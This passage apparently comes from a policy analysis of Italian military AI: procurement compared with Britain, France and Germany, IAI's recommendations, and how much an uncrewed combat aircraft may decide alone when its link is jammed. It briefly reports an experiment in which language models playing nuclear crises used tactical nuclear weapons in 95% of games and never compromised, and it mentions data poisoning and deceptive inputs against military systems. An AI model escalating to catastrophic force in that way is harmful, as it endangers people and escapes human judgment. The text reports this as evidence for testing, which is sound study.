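| United Kingdom | Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 | Defence AI Centre, since 2022 | More than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", announced in 2025 | ASGARD, an army targeting system; trial in Estonia, 2025 | 2.4 |

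The amounts in the money column cannot be used to rank the countries, because France's figure is for an agency, Britain's is for one large project and Germany's is for equipment of every kind. The percentages are easier to compare, though Italy's figure includes the recount that Marrone describes.

Gilli and his co-authors were right about Italy as far as dates are concerned. Its strategy came three and a half years after Britain's and nearly two years after the French ministry's. But a strategy document is a poor measure of progress. Germany ordered AI for combat aircraft without first publishing a ministry-wide AI strategy like Britain's.

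Differences in how the countries acquire software probably matter more. AMIAD employs engineers who build AI models, so France can change some of its software without reopening a contract. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review set targets of two years to reach a contract for major platforms, one year for upgrades to them and three months for commercial products that the forces can use quickly. It also reserved at least 10% of the equipment budget for new technologies. British procurement has missed many targets, but auditors can check whether it meets these. Germany kept tighter parliamentary control. As of 2025, the Bundestag's budget committee had to approve every defence contract above €25 million.

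The Italian ministry is aware of the gap. In its Digital Strategy, it names France, Germany and the United Kingdom as reference countries and says that states with ambitions like Italy's have adopted "agile" procurement cycles. Adopting a version of the British time limits would be a fairly easy first step for Italy.

### IAI's advice and the ministry's plans

Some of IAI's recommendations since 2015 appear in the 2026 strategies, most clearly cooperation with industry. Speakers at the Forza NEC launch wanted the ministry and companies to share goals, and in 2026 Calcagno and Marrone advised the services to work out requirements with suppliers. The Defence AI Strategy has a strand on industry and gives more attention to start-ups and other small companies. This is sensible, since a firm with 20 employees cannot wait three years for its first payment. LIAD could help by testing a small company's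 software before the army commits to a large contract.

The ministry has done less to make funding predictable. In 2015, IAI called certainty about future investment fundamental, and uncertain funding was already hurting Forza NEC. A company deciding whether to hire engineers for Italian military work needs to know how much the technology fund will spend in each of the next two years.

IAI wanted European armies to agree on requirements and develop common technologies. The Digital Strategy follows NATO's plans for shared data, but the AI strategy also seeks "technological sovereignty", including Italian computing capacity and close control over AI systems. Cooperation and sovereignty are both reasonable aims, but if each large ally insists on its own models and computers, Europe will pay for the same work several times, and IAI's 2015 warning about national rivalries will apply again.

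Skills are the hardest part to judge. IAI's 2026 study recommended that officers of many ranks learn the multi-domain approach, and the AI strategy includes training. Pay, which Christie also raised, is a separate difficulty. The August draft law would allow military cybersecurity specialists to serve on contracts of up to 13 years, with extra payments when they extend their contracts. The fund for cyber incentives would start at €1.57 million in 2027 and reach €15 million a year only in 2036. If each specialist received €10,000, the first year's money would cover 157 people. AI engineers, who are also in high demand at private companies, would need a similar scheme.

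The overlap between IAI's advice and the strategies is weak evidence of influence. Crosetto approved the AI strategy in January 2026. The multi-domain study came out that February and IAI's study of AI and Italian defence in September, so neither could have shaped the strategy unless officials saw drafts or talked to the researchers beforehand. Crosetto's place on the 2015 panel shows that he knew IAI's work on Forza NEC, but as head of the industry association he would already have known that companies want steady funding and closer contact with the ministry. NATO is a better-documented source for the ministry's plans on data, since the Digital Strategy sets out the alliance's goals and deadlines and presents its own aims as consistent with them.

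## Uncrewed weapons and human oversight

Most of the software in the ministry's plans advises people who have time to reject its advice. An uncrewed combat aircraft may have to make a decision within seconds, possibly without radio contact. In its work on these aircraft, IAI therefore has to say how much a machine should decide alone.

Calcagno and Marrone (2023), in *Above and Beyond*, distinguish uncrewed combat aircraft from the armed drones that most air forces own. The Reaper, an American drone that Italy flies, reaches about 440 km/h and suited wars in which the enemy had few air defences. An uncrewed combat aircraft usually has at least two of three features: stealth, high speed, and a larger load of advanced weapons. The editors and six other contributors relied partly on interviews with unnamed people between August and October 2023. IAI's *Stato dell'arte dei velivoli da combattimento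 senza pilota e prospettive future* (2024) is an eight-page Italian summary of their study.

### Why the aircraft needs autonomy

An operator controls an uncrewed aircraft mainly through a radio link that needs a clear line of sight. An enemy can jam or hack the link, and a mountain can block it. CSIS's *The Evolution of Airpower* lists jamming among the factors that have shaped air operations in Ukraine and the Middle East. In IAI's study, Michelangelo Freyrie finds that electronic measures worked particularly well against armed drones. Calcagno concludes that an aircraft built for such a war needs some autonomy.

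His second reason is that AI reacts much faster than a pilot. This argument threatens human control much more than the one about jamming, because it supports letting the aircraft decide even when the link works, rather than only when it fails.

Autonomy also depends on where the computers are. If the crewed fighter analyses the sensor data for its uncrewed partner, jamming the link between them cuts the partner off from the analysis as well as from the pilot. An uncrewed aircraft that can operate without the link has to carry the computers itself, and they add weight, take up space and use electrical power.

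As of December 2023, Freyrie knew of no reports of an uncrewed combat aircraft using AI to fire its weapons. The recorded cases involved munitions that circle in search of a target. Calcagno thought that aircraft that could complete whole missions alone were still far off. AI has improved so much since then that this estimate is a poor guide to what engineers could build today.

### When the link fails

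Suppose an Italian fighter pilot is directing an uncrewed aircraft flying 40 kilometres ahead. Before take-off, a commander gave it an area to search and permission to attack mobile missile launchers more than 500 metres from any village. The aircraft finds a vehicle that looks like a launcher, and the enemy starts jamming.

| Decision | In the loop, link working | In the loop, link jammed | On the loop, link working | On the loop, link jammed |
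|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and dodging missiles | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identifying the vehicle | Machine proposes, pilot checks | Machine | Machine, pilot can check | Machine |
| Choosing the target and firing | Pilot | Nobody, so no attack | Machine, pilot can stop it | Machine |
| Calling off the attack | Pilot | No attack to call off | Pilot or machine | Machine, if its instructions cover the case |

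Under a "human on the loop" rule, the pilot can override an uncrewed aircraft only while the communications link works. Once the enemy jams the link, the aircraft is as autonomous as one with no supervisor. The rule does not settle whether the aircraft may still attack after losing contact, so an air force that accepts it has to decide that separately.

The in-the-loop rule also doesn't account for changes after the pilot approves an attack. Suppose the pilot gives approval, the jamming starts, and a bus stops beside the launcher before the aircraft fires. The pilot's decision did not take the bus into account. One remedy is to let approvals expire. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers five kilometres in 20 seconds, so an approval lasting that long may be enough to finish an attack already under way.

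If an uncrewed aircraft holds fire when it is jammed, the launcher may survive and later shoot down a crewed aircraft. The uncrewed aircraft can still record the launcher's position, fly out of the jamming and report it, but the launcher may have moved by then.

### What IAI recommends

In the conclusions of IAI's study, Marrone and Nones favour keeping a human in the loop, "as opposed to merely human-on-the-loop". People would set the mission's area, rules of engagement (when the aircraft may use force) and general posture, and would take "key decisions".

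However, the two authors then write that people should take part in planning the mission and defining its rules, but "not necessarily in its execution as dictated by the tactical scenario". This is hard to reconcile with the definition of "in the loop" used in Calcagno's chapter, which requires people to make critical decisions "like selecting targets and pulling the trigger". In the example, the commander planned the mission and defined the permitted targets. If the jammed aircraft then fired on its own, it would meet the standard in the conclusions but not the chapter's definition.

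Marrone and Nones do not say whether firing is a key decision, and the meaning of their recommendation depends on the answer. If it is, the aircraft has to hold fire when it loses contact; otherwise, IAI is recommending something close to autonomy within preset limits, under a name that suggests much tighter control. The ministry could not write a specification from the recommendation until somebody settled this.

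The institute's reasons for keeping people in the loop are partly political. It expects human oversight to reassure politicians and the public, since arming American drones was already sensitive in Italy, Germany and Britain. It also wants the armed forces to keep an important part in decisions. Calcagno expects Western countries to prefer this approach more often for ethical and legal reasons than because of the technology's limits. But reassurance is a weak basis for a rule, because a pilot who presses a button without looking at the target may reassure the public as much as one who checks it.

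### How much a pilot can supervise

Marrone and Nones also warn against letting human control become a bottleneck and against giving pilots more information and requests than they can manage. They want a balance between autonomy and supervision, with AI helping in the cockpit and on the ground as well as in the uncrewed aircraft. At a laboratory in Turin, Leonardo is testing how many aircraft a pilot can manage.

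The US Air Force has planned to pair two or more uncrewed aircraft with each fighter, and Russian sources have described one fighter coordinating up to four. If each uncrewed aircraft required three decisions a minute and the pilot needed ten seconds to examine each one, two aircraft would take up all of the pilot's time, and four would require two minutes of attention every minute. With four aircraft, a pilot who kept 45 seconds of each minute for flying would have just over one second per decision.

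Calcagno suggests that an operator in a control room might need much less training than a pilot to direct several highly autonomous aircraft. Pilots who direct them from a cockpit would need more training than they get now. Control-room operators would have more time for each request, but their longer radio links would be more exposed to enemy jamming.

Approval is a formality when operators have one second per request, and Silvestri explains why it can become one even when they have longer. An operator who wrongly rejects the machine's proposal takes all the blame, while one who approves a bad proposal shares it with the machine. Approving is therefore safer for the operator's career, even when it endangers people near the target. Silvestri adds that in Gaza, where Israeli forces used AI to help identify fighters, urgency sometimes seemed to favour attacking in doubtful cases. He presents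 this as an impression, and it is weaker evidence than his argument about blame.

An air force could test how well pilots catch the machine's errors by mixing 20 false targets into 100 requests during an exercise and counting how many the pilots reject. If they rejected only three, they would be catching 15% of the errors, and the in-the-loop rule would be providing little human oversight.

### The case for binding limits

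Battistelli and colleagues consider "meaningful human control" necessary for complying with humanitarian law. An attacker has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, for example, and somebody has to answer for the choice. They argue that speed, complicated surroundings and mental strain undermine this control in both autonomous weapons and decision-support software. An autonomous weapon can make the decision itself, while decision-support software can lead people to hand it over without noticing. In either case, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a decision to kill was made, or to hold anyone legally responsible for it.

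Military AI also poses technical dangers. An enemy can corrupt the data a system learns from or design inputs that fool it, and the system may behave in ways its developers did not foresee. When both sides use fast systems, leaders may also have too little time to stop an accidental escalation. These dangers are reasons for both better testing and a treaty, since testing in one country does not make another country's weapons safer.

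The report sorts governments into three groups. "Liberalisers" oppose legally binding bans, "prohibitionists" want a total ban, and "dualists" would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

IAI's contributors provide most of a military argument against requiring human permission to fire, although they were not responding to this report. An aircraft that must wait for permission is easier to jam and slower to react. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a defence institute in London, writes that Russia and China have struggled to match the quality of Western pilot training, so uncrewed aircraft may appeal to them even more than to the United States and its allies. If those countries let their aircraft fire without permission, Western pilots could face opponents that react faster.

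This reply is convincing against a ban on all autonomy, but less so against the dualist position. For example, a drone flying at 40 metres per second and detected two kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, so an operator facing ten at once has five seconds for each. Letting a gun fire automatically at small drones over a military base is a much smaller step than letting an aircraft choose which vehicles to destroy near a village, and a treaty could treat the two differently. Near a civilian airport, even the gun would need stricter rules. In 2020, IAI called for policymakers, the armed and security forces, and industry to coordinate on countering drones, and all of them would have a part in writing such rules.

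Verification is a harder problem for any treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could let an aircraft fire without the human approval it previously required. Governments would have to show one another their code or mission records, which few would do willingly.

Silvestri would like governments to negotiate basic principles for every AI system, but he thinks an agreement is very probably impossible for now. The United States and China each want superiority, private investment far exceeds public investment, and many institutions lack the power or expertise to control the technology. Drawing on a Chatham House study, he suggests preparing for the moment when a major crisis makes governments more willing to agree. They could list useful measures now and open channels between the people who would have to manage the crisis.

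### Control before the battle

Silvestri also expects jamming and the advantage of speed to make control during a battle very limited, if not impossible. He therefore wants people to exercise control earlier, with designers building in limits that the machine cannot override and commanders giving it careful instructions during planning. His position is close to the looser reading of IAI's recommendation, but he is more open about how little control may remain once fighting starts.

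In the example, the 500-metre zone around the village is such a limit. It works without a radio link, and lawyers can examine it in advance. But limits like this protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw. No rule covers a bus stopping beside the launcher, and a rule that allows attacks only on launchers does not help if the software mistakes a crane for one.

Commanders would also have to know how the machine tends to behave, which Silvestri calls its "personality". He cites an experiment at King's College London in which language models played out nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and none compromised or withdrew. An aircraft hunting for launchers would run different software on a much narrower task, so the result is weak evidence of how it would behave. The experiment does show why an air force should test a system in situations its planners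 hope to avoid.

Silvestri also discusses who should set the limits, citing a dispute in the United States between the defence department and one of its main AI suppliers over how the department could use the supplier's system. He doubts that either a company or a ministry official should settle such questions, and asks for an arrangement closer to the rule of law.

### Italian rules and opinion

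Neither Italy's general law on AI nor the EU's AI Act specifies what an uncrewed military aircraft may do when it is jammed. The Italian law, Law 132 of 2025, excludes what the armed forces do for defence purposes, although they must still respect constitutional rights and freedoms. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Humanitarian law continues to apply in both cases.

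The Defence AI Strategy's commitment to human control could cover every column of the table except the last. The Italian Ministry of Defence calls adopting AI "an essential strategic and political imperative". A ministry that adopts AI quickly needs precise oversight rules more than a cautious one does, because its officers will have less time to work them out case by case.

In interviews published in 2023, 15 senior Italian defence officials discussed what AI would mean for their organisation, which ethical problems it raised and who should act. They were keen to deal with the ethics but had trouble turning that interest into a system that would work across the organisation. They wanted practical training and guidance on managing risk and on how people and machines should work together. One said the ministry needed a "philosopher nerd" rather than an ordinary one. Some looked to the EU for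 ethical leadership, although NATO usually matters more to Italian officers.

The interviews help show what leaders thought they lacked, but they have limits. Fifteen leaders cannot represent the pilots and operators who would use the systems. The participants did not know the academic literature, so the interviewers gave them two sets of ethical guidelines, one from the EU, which may have encouraged them to mention it. One of the two interviewers had led the ministry's centre for advanced defence studies. The research did not specifically address lethal autonomous weapons, where the disagreement about oversight is sharpest.

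Calcagno and Marrone believe that public concern about armed drones reflects real problems, including who makes the decisions, but also biases linked to a "killer robot" narrative. Battistelli and Francesca Farruggia examine Italian opinion more closely in the Archivio Disarmo report, using a poll that the institute ran in 2025. They separate considered opinions from emotional attitudes and look at how much people know about autonomous weapons, which is better than assuming that opposition comes from films. Still, a respondent asked about "autonomous weapons" may picture a robot hunting people, but might accept a gun that shoots down drones over a barracks.

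### What Italy has bought and could build

Politics has already delayed the arming of Italian drones. Italy ordered its first Predators in 2001 but did not ask Washington for permission to arm its Reapers until 2012. Washington agreed in 2015, but the defence ministry waited until its 2021–2023 plan to announce €168 million for the work, spread over seven years. Calcagno and Marrone connect this delay with a wider reluctance among Italian leaders to speak frankly about what the armed forces do.

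Italian industry had started well. Alenia Aermacchi, now part of Leonardo, flew a jet-powered uncrewed demonstrator called Sky-X in 2005. Italian companies then developed the weapon bay and other important parts of nEUROn, a French-led stealth demonstrator that first flew in 2012. One of its aims was to show that an aircraft could detect and recognise targets autonomously. There was no joint successor, and Italy invested very little of its own money and fell behind.

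Italy also committed just under €2 billion to 15 Eurodrones, large surveillance aircraft that can carry weapons. Ottavia Credi, who wrote the study's European chapter, considers them poorly suited to airspace a capable enemy defends. They may still be useful for peacekeeping and surveillance, where the operator is more likely to have a working link and time to look at the target.

Marrone and Nones recommend developing the more demanding aircraft through GCAP, the combat aircraft programme with Britain and Japan. They want Italy to spend early on research and the air force to set clear requirements, without ruling out other national or joint projects. As of December 2023, it was unclear whether all three countries would develop the uncrewed aircraft together. Any new design would have to work with the F-35, which all three fly, so the United States would need to open parts of that aircraft's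 systems to foreign technology.

The recommendation fits IAI's usual preference for cooperation, but it also has a practical basis. Helping to write the software lets a country decide what the aircraft does when it loses contact, a decision that a buyer of a finished aircraft may have to leave to the manufacturer. Italy could face this issue before GCAP delivers anything, because TurDef has linked the air force's new armed drones to the Turkish company Baykar, which is developing Kizilelma, a jet-powered uncrewed combat aircraft. If Italy bought an aircraft of this kind, the contract would need to give the air force the right to inspect, test and change how the aircraft behaves when it loses contact.
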